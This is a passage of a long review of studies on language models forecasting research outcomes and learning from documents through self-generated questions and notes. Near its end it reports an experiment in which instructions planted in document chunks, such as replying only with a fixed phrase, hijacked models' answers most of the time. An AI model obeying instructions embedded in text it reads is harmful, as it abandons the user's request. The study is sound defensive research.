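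Luo and colleagues then trained one of the seven-billion-parameter models further on about 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. The training was ordinary next-token prediction, with no questions, answers or labels. The model was already ahead of the experts, and the training improved its score by 3%, to 86% according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

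On this task the models outperformed a large group of practising experts, which comes close to outperforming the best people in the field. However, the experts worked individually and from memory. If neuroscientists made independent errors and found every item equally hard, a majority vote among eleven of them would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the average model. The models and the neuroscientists also found different items difficult, and Luo and colleagues report that combining their judgements gives better results than either alone. BrainBench doesn't test whether a model can produce knowledge that nobody had, because scientists had already run every experiment in it.

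### Later tests of predicting research results

Several studies have compared language models with groups of human forecasters. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4's forecasts of the study's effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, although it overestimated effect sizes. A model that averages over its sources should perform about as well as a crowd, so these results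 fit the voting explanation.

A crowd's majority vote can also be unreliable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts in language processing which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The majority view of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, no better than chance. The experts were often misled by ideas with complicated mathematics, and voting cannot remove a mistake that the voters share.

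GPT-4.1 did no better than chance until Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas. Another language model had extracted the ideas and their results from published papers, so the training was close to self-supervised and used no human labels. With a tool for finding related papers, the trained model got 29 of the 45 pairs right, two more than the best expert on each topic would have scored. But 45 pairs are too few to show that it outperforms leading researchers. Its 77% accuracy on the full test of 1,585 pairs is firmer evidence that it learned something from the papers.

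BrainBench's format probably made the task easier for models, because they only had to choose between two answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also asked for free-form and numerical predictions, using 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and experts in the relevant subfields were right about 20% of the time. The best models therefore did better than the average expert.

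The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered most predictable and about 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. The models scored about 20% on both. But on BrainBench, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves, so models may contain information about their reliability that their self-ratings don't reflect well.

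*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between choosing from a list and forecasting. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind a future advance from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

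Newer models do well on some forecasts of this kind. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 predicted correctly in 82% of cases whether a proposed change would help or harm a machine learning system. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of economics studies from their published plans. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other studies. Neither paper includes human forecasts of the same results, so the models' scores cannot be compared with human performance. Both models were also trained extensively after pretraining, so it is impossible to say how much of their skill came from predicting text.

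## Autonomous Learning: a model that questions itself about books

ChessFormer learned from text only by predicting it. In Autonomous Learning, Ji and colleagues have a model write a question about each passage, answer it with the passage in view, and then train to give the same answer from memory. They compare this to a student who reads a textbook, closes it and tries to recall what it said. They say the method needs only a language model and a collection of documents.

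### The two stages of study

In the open-book stage, the researchers show the model a passage with a prompt. The prompt asks for a question that the passage answers fully but that doesn't mention the passage, followed by an answer that doesn't reveal where it came from. Call the question $q$ and this open-book answer $a_o$. Training then reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{open}} = -\log P(a_o \mid q; \theta_1)$$

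where $\theta_1$ stands for the parameters in training, which start as a copy of the original model's. This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, with the model in the annotator's place. The passage does not appear in the formula. The model could see it while writing the answer, but in training it gets only the question, so it has to store what the passage said in order to lower the loss.

The closed-book stage starts from the model that the open-book stage produced. For each passage this model writes a new question and a new open-book answer. It then answers the same question without the passage, which gives a closed-book answer $a_c$. The researchers apply DPO, the method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and always make the open-book answer the preferred one:

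$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{closed}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h(a_o) - h(a_c)\big)\Big)$$

As in the general DPO loss, $h$ is the log ratio of an answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model, here a frozen copy of the model that finished the open-book stage. If the model remembers the passage perfectly and gives the same answer both times, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the answers differ, the difference should reflect something the model has failed to remember. Each stage makes three passes over its documents.

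One example in the paper uses a one-sentence document that describes an otter cracking open clams with a rock as a case of hunting. In the first round, the model asks how otters use tools to eat. Its open-book answer is that they crack clams with rocks, which shows their intelligence. Its closed-book answer is that they hold shellfish in their paws and slam them on rocks. Both answers are right, and the closed-book one is more informative about otters, but DPO still uses it as the rejected answer.

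In the second round, the model asks for a hunting technique that otters use. The open-book answer is again that they crack clams with rocks. The closed-book answer, that otters place a fish on a rock to drain the water from it before eating, is made up, so the pair corrects a real mistake. Ji and colleagues present the example as a sign of progress, writing that the closed-book answer fits the document better in the second round than in the first, but the answers they print show the opposite.

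### Results on nine tests

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. The smallest document set was the 1,326 elementary science facts behind OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. For medicine, the researchers split textbooks into passages of at most 512 tokens. The model learned from 156,960 passages for MedQA-en, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, 163,843 for MedQA-cn, its mainland Chinese counterpart, and 87,096 for CNPLE, the 2023 Chinese pharmacist licensing exam. The largest set was one million Wikipedia documents, paired with five tests of factual knowledge.

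Ji and colleagues compared the method with three others that used the same documents. The first trained the model further on them with ordinary next-token prediction. The second, retrieval, left the model unchanged but searched the documents and gave it four relevant passages with each test question. The third was a form of supervised fine-tuning. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Starting model | Next-token prediction | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Autonomous Learning |
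|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 35.0 | 37.0 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| MedQA-en | 30.5 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| MedQA-cn | 26.2 | 42.6 | 28.4 | 52.4 | 58.2 |
| CNPLE | 19.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| Wikipedia (average of five) | 38.4 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 44.6 |

Autonomous Learning came first in every row. The CNPLE result is the hardest to dismiss because candidates sat that exam in October 2023, after Llama 2 came out, so the model cannot have seen the questions in pretraining.

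The advantage over retrieval is less secure. On Wikipedia, retrieval scored higher on two of the five tests, Natural Questions (43.6% to 39.2%) and TriviaQA (71.5% to 69.1%). The average also gives a test of 694 questions the same weight as one of 11,313. If every question counts equally, both methods score 46.7%.

The questions in OpenBookQA and MedQA-en put retrieval at a disadvantage. Paid online workers wrote each OpenBookQA question from a science fact, and had to revise it if a search program could answer it (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*). Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), who introduced the MedQA exams in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, had doctors check the textbook passages returned by a keyword search. They reported that the first five passages contained useful evidence for only about 10% of the US questions.

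For the mainland Chinese questions the figure was about 89%, so retrieval should have helped a lot. But it raised Llama 2's score only from 26.2% to 28.4%, and guessing gives 25%. Llama 2's mostly English training text might explain this, but Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company, also started near chance, at 27.4%. Autonomous Learning raised its score to 59.4%. Perhaps neither model could at first answer in the required format. If so, some of Baichuan 2's 32-point gain would come from learning the format rather than medicine.

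The kind of question also affects how much the method helps. Jin and colleagues classified 100 questions from each country's exam. In the Chinese sample, 75% asked for a single piece of knowledge, while 98% of the US sample described a patient and needed several steps of reasoning. Training a model to recall passages should therefore help more with the Chinese exam, and it did, raising the score by 32 points compared with 7 on the US exam.

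### What the rejected answers contribute

Ji and colleagues also removed or reordered parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | OpenBookQA | MedQA-en | MedQA-cn | CNPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.0 | 30.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Open-book stage only | 40.0 | 32.4 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
| Closed-book stage only | 44.4 | 33.7 | 52.6 | 42.3 |
| Closed-book stage, then open-book | 48.4 | 35.2 | 54.3 | 44.1 |
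| Both stages, without the closed-book answer in the loss | 33.6 | 28.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Both stages, without the reference model | 51.2 | 35.6 | 56.1 | 43.6 |
| Full method | 53.0 | 37.5 | 58.2 | 46.4 |

The closed-book stage helped more than the open-book stage on all four tests, and switching the order of the stages changed scores by two to five points. Keeping both stages but removing the closed-book answer from the DPO loss left the model below its starting score on three of the four tests.

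The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Without a rejected answer, the closed-book loss only makes open-book answers more probable, which the open-book stage has already done, and more of the same training damages the model. Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because the researchers say scores level off under longer open-book training, whereas here the MedQA-cn score fell from 51.4% after the open-book stage to 25.4%, which is chance. That drop suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Whatever the cause, the method depends on showing the model an answer to avoid as well as one to copy.

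When the researchers ran the closed-book stage on only 30% of the documents, the model kept about four-fifths of the stage's usual benefit. Its OpenBookQA score, for example, rose from 40.0% to 50.2%, compared with 53.0% for the full set. The benefit should have shrunk roughly in proportion to the number of passages if the contrast between the two stages mainly helped the model fill gaps in its memory of particular passages. One explanation for the smaller drop is that textbooks repeat material. Another is that the stage teaches a general skill, such as answering directly and without embellishment, that carries over to passages the model has not revisited. With only 5% of the documents, the benefit disappeared on two tests, OpenBookQA and CNPLE, where the model scored about a point lower than with the open-book stage alone.

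### How much annotation remained

Ji and colleagues write that the model improves "without the need for annotated data from human, GPT-4 and others". Their method needs no new annotation of the documents, but it starts from a Llama 2 model that Meta had already tuned on human demonstrations and preference judgements. That tuning enabled the model to follow a prompt to write a question and answer it. The researchers list this dependence as a limitation. They suggest that a chat model such as ChatGPT could write training examples for a model that can't follow instructions.

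*Unlocking LLMs’ Self-Improvement Capacity with Autonomous Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, adds that GPT-4 wrote examples to prepare the models for the task, 1,000 for the science facts and 10,000 for each of the other subjects. The main scores are the same as in 2024, which implies that GPT-4 had contributed to those as well. But its contribution was small. When Llama 2 wrote the preparatory examples itself, after seeing a few samples, it scored 36.7% on MedQA-en instead of 37.5%, and 51.4% on OpenBookQA instead of 53.0%.

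No experiment started from a base model that had never been tuned on human annotations. Ji and colleagues make a more modest claim about this in the 2025 version than in the original, writing that they aim to build on the abilities that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning provide, "rather than replacing these techniques".

Both versions also conclude that Autonomous Learning outperforms fine-tuning on human annotations, but the experiments did not test this. In 2024 the researchers said their fine-tuning baseline used a large amount of manually annotated data, but no person annotated any of the documents. They then explained that a stronger model wrote the examples for 10% of the documents and the model in training wrote the rest.

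This baseline is therefore nearly the same as the open-book stage, in which the model writes all the examples. The scores support this, since fine-tuning beat the open-book stage alone by only 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four exams. Autonomous Learning's lead of 4 to 11 points over fine-tuning on those exams measures the value of adding a closed-book stage. It provides little evidence about whether a model's questions are better than a person's.

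Human-labelled data for a real comparison already existed. OpenBookQA has 4,957 training questions with correct answers, MedQA-en has 10,178 and MedQA-cn has 27,400. The researchers reasonably left these out because they wanted to study learning without labels, but results from 2020 give some idea of how much the labels help. Jin and colleagues trained language models far smaller than Llama 2 on the labelled questions and let them search the textbooks during the test. Their best model scored 36.7% on MedQA-en, about the same as Autonomous Learning's 37.5%, and 70.1% on MedQA-cn, 12 points more than Autonomous Learning. The comparison favours the 2020 models because they were trained on questions from the same exams, but their results still contradict any general claim that annotation holds a model back at this level.

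### A teacher that nobody corrects

The documents are the training's only link to anything outside the model. Ji and colleagues argue in the 2025 version that this link prevents model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on model-generated text. Real text enters at every step, but the model trains only on its own account of what the text says, and no step in the method checks this account.

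The method can therefore go wrong in several ways. The textbook may be mistaken or out of date. The model may misread a correct passage, for instance by attaching a dose to the wrong drug. The open-book stage then teaches the error, and the closed-book stage can reinforce it. The model may also add claims that the passage doesn't support, as it did with the remark about otters' intelligence. And if the model remembers correctly but misreads the passage, DPO trains it to abandon the right answer.

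A smaller problem is that the two answers can differ in form as well as content. In the 2024 version of the otter example, one closed-book answer begins with a leftover formatting tag that the open-book answer lacks. DPO rewards any change that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, so the model can reduce its loss partly by learning to drop such tags.

### The promised loop

Ji and colleagues describe Autonomous Learning as a loop in which the model generates content, evaluates it, improves and generates again. Repeating the loop matters for surpassing human level because a single round of study can add only so much. In the 2024 experiments, however, the model went through each stage once, with three passes over the documents per stage, and did not repeat the process after improving.

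In one experiment in the 2025 version, which comes closer to a loop, Ji and colleagues paused closed-book training at fixed intervals to have the updated model write new open-book and closed-book answers. Renewing the answers every 65,536 training examples raised MedQA-en from 37.5% to 38.3% and CNPLE from 46.4% to 47.9%. That is about 10 more correct answers on MedQA-en and 14 on CNPLE, and the researchers had tried four intervals, so chance could account for the gains. Renewing the answers every 4,096 examples lowered the scores to 35.2% and 44.6%, worse than not renewing them. The researchers suspect that the model overfits to what it has seen most recently.

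That result is a poor sign for the loop. AlphaGo Zero's training targets improved as its network did. If open-book answers improved in the same way, frequent renewal should help.

Ji and colleagues also expect the method to become "increasingly effective as the model improves", a prediction that can be tested against the paper's own figures. It is close to the premise that a model's understanding of a text may come to exceed an annotator's. In 2025 the team applied the method to two newer models of similar size, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Stronger models have fewer mistakes left to correct, so a fair measure is the share of the starting model's errors that training removed.

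| Model | OpenBookQA | MedQA-en | CNPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 35.0 → 53.0 (28% of errors removed) | 30.5 → 37.5 (10%) | 19.3 → 46.4 (34%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 78.6 → 82.9 (20%) | 38.6 → 43.1 (7%) | 31.0 → 48.1 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 36.8 → 54.8 (28%) | 33.5 → 39.1 (8%) | 56.0 → 67.8 (27%) |

The newer models gained less than Llama 2, or at best the same. These results don't support the prediction, but three models of seven or eight billion parameters can't confirm or rule it out, since it concerns much more capable systems. The newer models' CNPLE scores also call for more caution than Llama 2's, because both models came out after the exam and their training data may include its questions.

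### How the scores compare with human scores

Mihaylov and colleagues put human accuracy on OpenBookQA close to 92%. They measured it with online workers who had no special training, and kept only questions that at least four out of five workers had answered correctly. The figure is a fair standard for how well ordinary adults answer elementary science questions. Llama 2 reached 53.0% after training on the facts from which other workers had written the questions. Llama 3.1 reached 82.9%, but it had already scored 78.6% before this training.

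For the US medical exam, *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) lists a passing score of 60% and an expert score of 87%. Jin and colleagues had declined to give a single human figure because the best students get nearly full marks while others fail. Llama 2's 37.5% and the 43.1% that Llama 3.1 achieved with the same method are both well below the passing score.

Other models had already passed the expert score when Ji and colleagues published their paper. According to *AgentClinic* (2024), the best result on MedQA rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, seven months before their paper came out. So Autonomous Learning brought Llama 2 roughly to the level of the best models of 2021.

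More recent results raise doubts about what the MedQA-en scores measured. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 1,273 questions, and they scored between 67.5% and 94.7%. One of them, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, had not gone through Autonomous Learning, yet it scored at least 24 points higher than a model of the same name did after that training in Ji and colleagues' study. The main reason is probably that Nananukul and Kejriwal had the models reason before answering, whereas Ji and colleagues had theirs answer directly. If so, Llama 3.1 already had much of the knowledge that the exam requires, and having it reason first brought out far more of that knowledge than studying the textbooks did.

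Even the scores above 87% are weaker evidence of expert ability than they seem. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices from the models they tested, average accuracy across their medical tests fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Autonomous Learning's medical results also all come from multiple-choice exams.

Ji and colleagues' method did not exceed human performance in any of the three senses. Its best OpenBookQA score was below that of the untrained workers, its US medical scores were far below those of experts, and exams with answer keys cannot test for new knowledge. The experiments were also well short of the point where a limit on human annotation could matter. Doctors who examined samples of 100 questions for Jin and colleagues found that the textbooks contained enough to answer 88% of the US questions and all of the mainland Chinese ones. After studying textbooks for the same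 exams, Llama 2 still missed 62% of the US questions and 42% of the Chinese ones, so most of its errors were on questions that could be answered from the textbooks.

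## Later methods for studying documents, and the errors they introduce

Llama 2 still missed many exam questions that could be answered from the textbooks it had studied using Ji and colleagues' method. Later researchers changed what the model writes about a document, how much it writes and which documents it studies. Their methods all rely on a model to turn the text into lessons, so poorly chosen lessons and wrong answers go straight into the training data.

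### Active Reading: study strategies of the model's own

A model that only paraphrases a document soon runs out of new ways to word it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Lin, Berges and colleagues had the model first plan how to study each document. The model reads the document and lists suitable strategies, such as making a timeline for a historical period. It then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training text. With the general prompt, the model looks for ways to remember everything in the document. With the exam-specific prompt, it imagines questions from the kind of test it will face, such as a trivia competition, and devises strategies for them.

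The main test, SimpleWikiQA, has 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia. A second, FinanceBench, covers companies' financial filings. For each method, a Llama 3.1 base model with eight billion parameters trained on about four billion words of text generated from the relevant documents. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training material | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, fact-finding questions | FinanceBench, all questions |
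|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, exam-specific prompt | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the documents in view | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model answered from memory about as well as the untrained model did when given the right articles. The untrained model's score is a modest standard, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 90.6% when given the same articles.

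Lin and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter model write the study material. The smaller model scored 62.3% after training on it, four points lower than after training on material it wrote itself. The larger model also scored higher after training on its own material (77.1%) than on the smaller model's (71.5%). The researchers suggest that a model learns best from text close to what it already understands. If so, a stronger model does not always write better study material for another model, which favours self-teaching. They did not compare either kind of material with lessons written by people.

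The team then applied the method to all six million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens. Recall of any particular fact fell as they added articles, until they raised the learning rate and mixed in more ordinary pretraining text. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full set of obscure questions, up from 7.3% and higher than the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of more ordinary questions, it gained only four points and stayed well behind the larger model.

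Other developers have since adopted Active Reading. *EVE* (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used it in training a 24-billion-parameter model for Earth science, in a European Space Agency project. A larger model chose the strategies, a model from the same family as the learner wrote the text, and other models filtered out poor material. After training, the model answered 96.4% of single-answer multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 83.5%. But Active Reading supplied only about a tenth of the training text, so it is hard to tell from this result how much the method contributed.

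### SEAL: rewarding notes that improve the model

In Active Reading, the model never finds out which strategies worked. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, addressed this with a method called SEAL, which trains a model to write more useful notes. For each passage:

1. The model writes notes, usually a list of things that the passage implies.
2. A copy of the model trains on the notes.
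3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The notes that led to the best score become an example for training the note-writer.

If $C$ is the passage, $\tau$ the set of questions about it and $\text{SE}$ the notes (the paper calls them a "self-edit"), the aim is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{SE} \sim P(\cdot \mid C;\, \theta)}\big[\, r(\text{SE}, \tau, \theta)\,\big]$$

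The reward $r$ depends on how well the copy answers the questions $\tau$ after training on the notes $\text{SE}$. Computing it takes a lot of computation because every set of notes needs its own training run. In each round, the researchers took 50 passages, had the model write five sets of notes per passage, and trained three copies on each set. These 750 small training runs took about six hours on two high-end processors.

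They ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. The test had 974 questions about 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Scores are again percentages.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
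| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

When studying one passage at a time, the model answers about seven more questions correctly with its own notes than with GPT-4.1's, too small a difference to show which notes are better. Even so, a model with seven billion parameters learned to write notes as useful to it as those of a much stronger model.

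But the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained note-writer for a "long" list of implications, the score rose from 39.7% to 49.3%, higher than two rounds of training had achieved with the original prompt. Two rounds of training with the new prompt added only 2.5 points, while training with three other prompts added 6 to 11. So part of what SEAL learned from its reward was probably to write more.

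SEAL also depends on human annotation. Paid online workers wrote SQuAD's questions, and the reward comes from the answers they supplied. The researchers acknowledge that this prevents them from training SEAL on unlabelled text. They suggest that the model could write the test questions itself while it has the passage in view, but it would then be tested on its own questions. Forgetting is another limitation, since the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it studied new ones.

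### More notes, and prompts written by people

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the SQuAD test in *SPA* with far more study material. SEAL's experiment with 200 passages had used five sets of notes per passage, while Tang's team generated up to 3,200 per passage, or about 120 million tokens in total. Their own method used seven fixed prompts they wrote based on research into how people learn, including one for a mind map and another for a discussion between two readers. In every method, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the material it then learned from.

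| Method | Correct answers from memory (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.3 |
| SEAL | 74.2 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 |
| Questions and answers | 89.6 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 |
| Seven human-written prompts | 91.3 |

The untrained model scored 91.4% with the passages in view, so the best methods left almost no room for improvement on this test. SEAL led when the amount of text was small but soon fell behind. Tang and colleagues found that its notes were much more repetitive than those of the other methods. Reinforcement learning had apparently narrowed the notes to one successful style, which helps when a passage gets five sets of notes but wastes effort when it gets thousands.

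Active Reading did less well on QuALITY, a test with documents of about 5,000 tokens. When the same larger model wrote the material for both methods, Active Reading scored 51.8% and the seven prompts scored 57.0%. For five of the documents, the team trained a separate model on the output of each strategy. Many of the model-devised strategies left the learner no better than before, or worse.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing self-devised teaching with human teaching, and the human prompts did at least as well. But people wrote only seven prompts, which the method reuses for every document, and they wrote none of the lessons. Writing seven prompts takes very little expert time, which is scarce.

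SQuAD may also be an easy case. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that existing methods gain less and less from adding more generated text or using a stronger model to write it, and that they still do worse than retrieval. Combining questions with rewritten documents gave better results than either alone.

### Autolearn: studying only what is surprising

Active Reading and SEAL treat every passage as true and worth studying. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) proposed a method meant to assess both. The model first computes its average next-token loss on each passage of a document. It skips passages with a loss below a threshold because they are already familiar.

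For each remaining passage, the model writes a series of questions and answers. The questions cover background facts, whether a specific causal step is possible, and what would follow if the passage were true. The model checks each answer against its existing knowledge, without the passage. If an answer about a causal step or an implication fails, the series ends there. The model trains on the answers that passed, on the passage itself and, where a series failed, usually on a note recording the doubt. An adjustment to the optimiser is meant to give more weight to passages that passed more checks.

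Choi tested the method on Qwen3-14B with 60 short science passages. Twenty were familiar, 20 reported real discoveries from after the model's training data ended, and 20 were plausible falsehoods. The model's surprise scores separated the familiar passages from the rest perfectly, but they were the same for real discoveries and falsehoods.

The self-questioning failed to distinguish the true passages from the false ones. Of the 20 true passages, 14 passed every check, as did 13 of the 19 false passages that Choi could test. All 19 false passages passed at least one check and contributed answers to the training data. Choi reports that the model often gave a plausible answer from general knowledge instead of testing the passage's particular claim. A well-made falsehood is consistent with general knowledge, so a model relying only on its own memory has little chance of catching it. The false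 passages did no measurable harm in this small test. Accuracy on questions about them was 42% before training and between 42% and 53% afterwards, depending on the learning rate.

Choi measured learning by asking the model 21 questions about the new discoveries, 50 times each. Average accuracy rose from 26.9% to 31.1%, compared with 29.3% after training on the raw passages. Five questions improved significantly and three got worse. One of the largest gains was on naming the material beneath a new graphene semiconductor, where accuracy rose from 6% to 54%. The 54% came from a version without the optimiser adjustment. With the adjustment, accuracy on that question was 48% and the overall average was the same, so the adjustment had no detectable benefit. Choi did not test questions written by people or by a stronger model.

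### Recalled facts or better reasoning

Most of these tests measure recall. SQuAD answers are stretches of text from the passage, and SimpleWikiQA answers are single facts. FinanceBench also has some questions that need calculation or inference, which allows a rough comparison. On its fact-finding questions, Active Reading with the general prompt achieved 78% of the untrained model's score with the documents in view, but over all questions it achieved only 60%. So studying the documents was a poorer substitute for having them in view when a question needed calculation or inference.

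WikiExpert gained factual knowledge but got worse at arithmetic and programming. Its score fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 48.0% to 39.4% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

The best evidence of something beyond recall comes from Tang and colleagues' test with questions that combine information from several articles. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 60.9% to 83.3% with Active Reading and to 86.6% with the seven prompts. But the untrained model's score suggests that many of the questions can be answered without the articles. In addition, GPT-4o-mini wrote the study material, so Qwen was not strictly teaching itself.

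Choi scored some answers for whether they explained the mechanism behind a discovery. Accuracy rose from 19% to 29%, or from four questions to six, both when the model trained on its own questions and when it trained on the raw passages. SEAL produced a larger gain on abstract puzzles, where the share of successful attempts rose from 20% before reinforcement learning to 72.5% after it. For these puzzles, however, the model chose training settings from a menu instead of studying documents. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

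The gains are therefore mainly in recalled facts, which cannot by themselves take a model beyond the authors of its documents.

| Method | What people supplied, besides the documents | What could correct a bad lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Active Reading | Prompts for devising and applying strategies | Nothing |
| SEAL | A prompt, and online workers' questions and answers | A test with an answer key |
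| Autolearn | Prompts with worked examples, and familiar passages for setting the threshold | The model's existing beliefs |

None of the three papers tested people on the same questions, so none can show that its method exceeded human performance.

### What a model asks about

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined the lessons produced by a standard procedure in which a model receives a random chunk of a document, writes a question or request about it, and answers with the chunk in view. They used five kinds of prompt, for factual questions, summaries, structured data, practical uses and creative discussion.

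The documents were a machine-learning paper called *Cartridges*, a set of medical records called LongHealth, and 16 research papers from a collection called QASPER. The researchers compared two Qwen3 models for writing questions, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They also used the larger model to mark which words of the chunk each question depended on, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand and with GPT-5.5.

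Some questions had no basis in the text at all.

| Documents | Unsupported questions, 4-billion model (%) | Unsupported questions, 32-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Cartridges* | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| LongHealth | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| QASPER | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The smaller model also left blanks in the question template unfilled in 13.8% of its *Cartridges* items, while the larger model left none. The larger model thus wrote better-formed questions but did not reliably avoid asking about things that were not in the text. These figures cover only the questions, not the answers. The share of wrong lessons could be higher, because a model can answer a well-founded question wrongly, or lower, because it can respond to an unfounded question by saying that the text does not cover it.

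Early questions covered much of each document, and later ones covered the same passages again. Final coverage was 93–94% of the text for *Cartridges*, 76–86% for LongHealth and 78–82% for QASPER. The gaps in LongHealth and QASPER remained even though the models wrote about 65,000 questions for each, more than one for every two tokens of text. Some of the missed text was surely not worth a question. But even among questions from the same kind of prompt, passages tended to receive either no questions or many.

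Using different kinds of prompt helped less than one might expect. For *Cartridges*, of the text that at least one of two kinds of prompt drew on, 55–68% was used by both. For the longer collections, the overlap was roughly 39–46%.

Whether models ask questions about a passage depends partly on its appearance. The passages they chose often contained numbers, markup, headings or citations, but this alone is weak evidence because research papers are full of such features. Alimaskina and colleagues therefore placed a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above paragraphs that were not prominent. The share of questions about those paragraphs rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although their content was unchanged.

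Stray markup had a much larger effect. The researchers created a fragment that looked like leftovers from a badly cleaned web page, with tags, invented identifiers and numbers, and scattered copies of it through the documents. Across six models from three families, an average of 85.3% of the questions about *Cartridges* concerned the fragment, compared with 52.6% for LongHealth and 61.8% for QASPER. Larger models were also affected. Sampling chunks increases the effect because chunks overlap, so one fragment can appear in many of them. With 30 copies in a document, more than half of the chunks contained at least half of a copy. Few real documents would be so badly contaminated, so these rates are best read as the results of a stress test.

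Tables cause a different problem. The team gave the 32-billion-parameter model a table of 600 cells and had it write 5,000 questions with each kind of prompt. The questions from factual prompts covered 504 cells, and 99.5% of those questions had support in the table. But 48% of the requests for summaries and 90% of the creative questions had no support. Varied study strategies are the main strength of Active Reading, but on tables like this one they mostly produce made-up content.

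The study had no questions written by people to compare with the model's. Human annotators also have habits and tire of long documents, so the results do not show that a model is worse than a person at choosing questions.

### When the document contains instructions

Instructions inside a document can also change the answers. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted short instructions into the middle of chunks, such as a rule to reply only with a fixed phrase. Across 17 kinds of instruction and the same six models, the answers followed the inserted instruction instead of the request 88% of the time on average.

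Four of the six models followed the fixed-phrase rule at least 99% of the time. All six nearly always followed an instruction to give the phrase and then a real answer, and this error is harder to notice because the output still looks like a proper answer. More capable models were sometimes more likely to follow the chunk's instructions. When the request was for a summary and the chunk forbade summaries, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters followed the chunk 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74% and the 32-billion model 95%. The smallest model seems to have stayed on task mainly because it could not carry out the competing instruction. All six models were small by 2026 standards, so the trend may not continue in the largest models.

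### How these faults become teaching errors

A person who reads a generated question can skip it if it is silly. A model in training cannot. Suppose that the training set has $N$ question-answer pairs of equal weight, that $n_s$ of them concern passage $s$, and that $\ell_s$ is the model's average loss on those. The total loss is then

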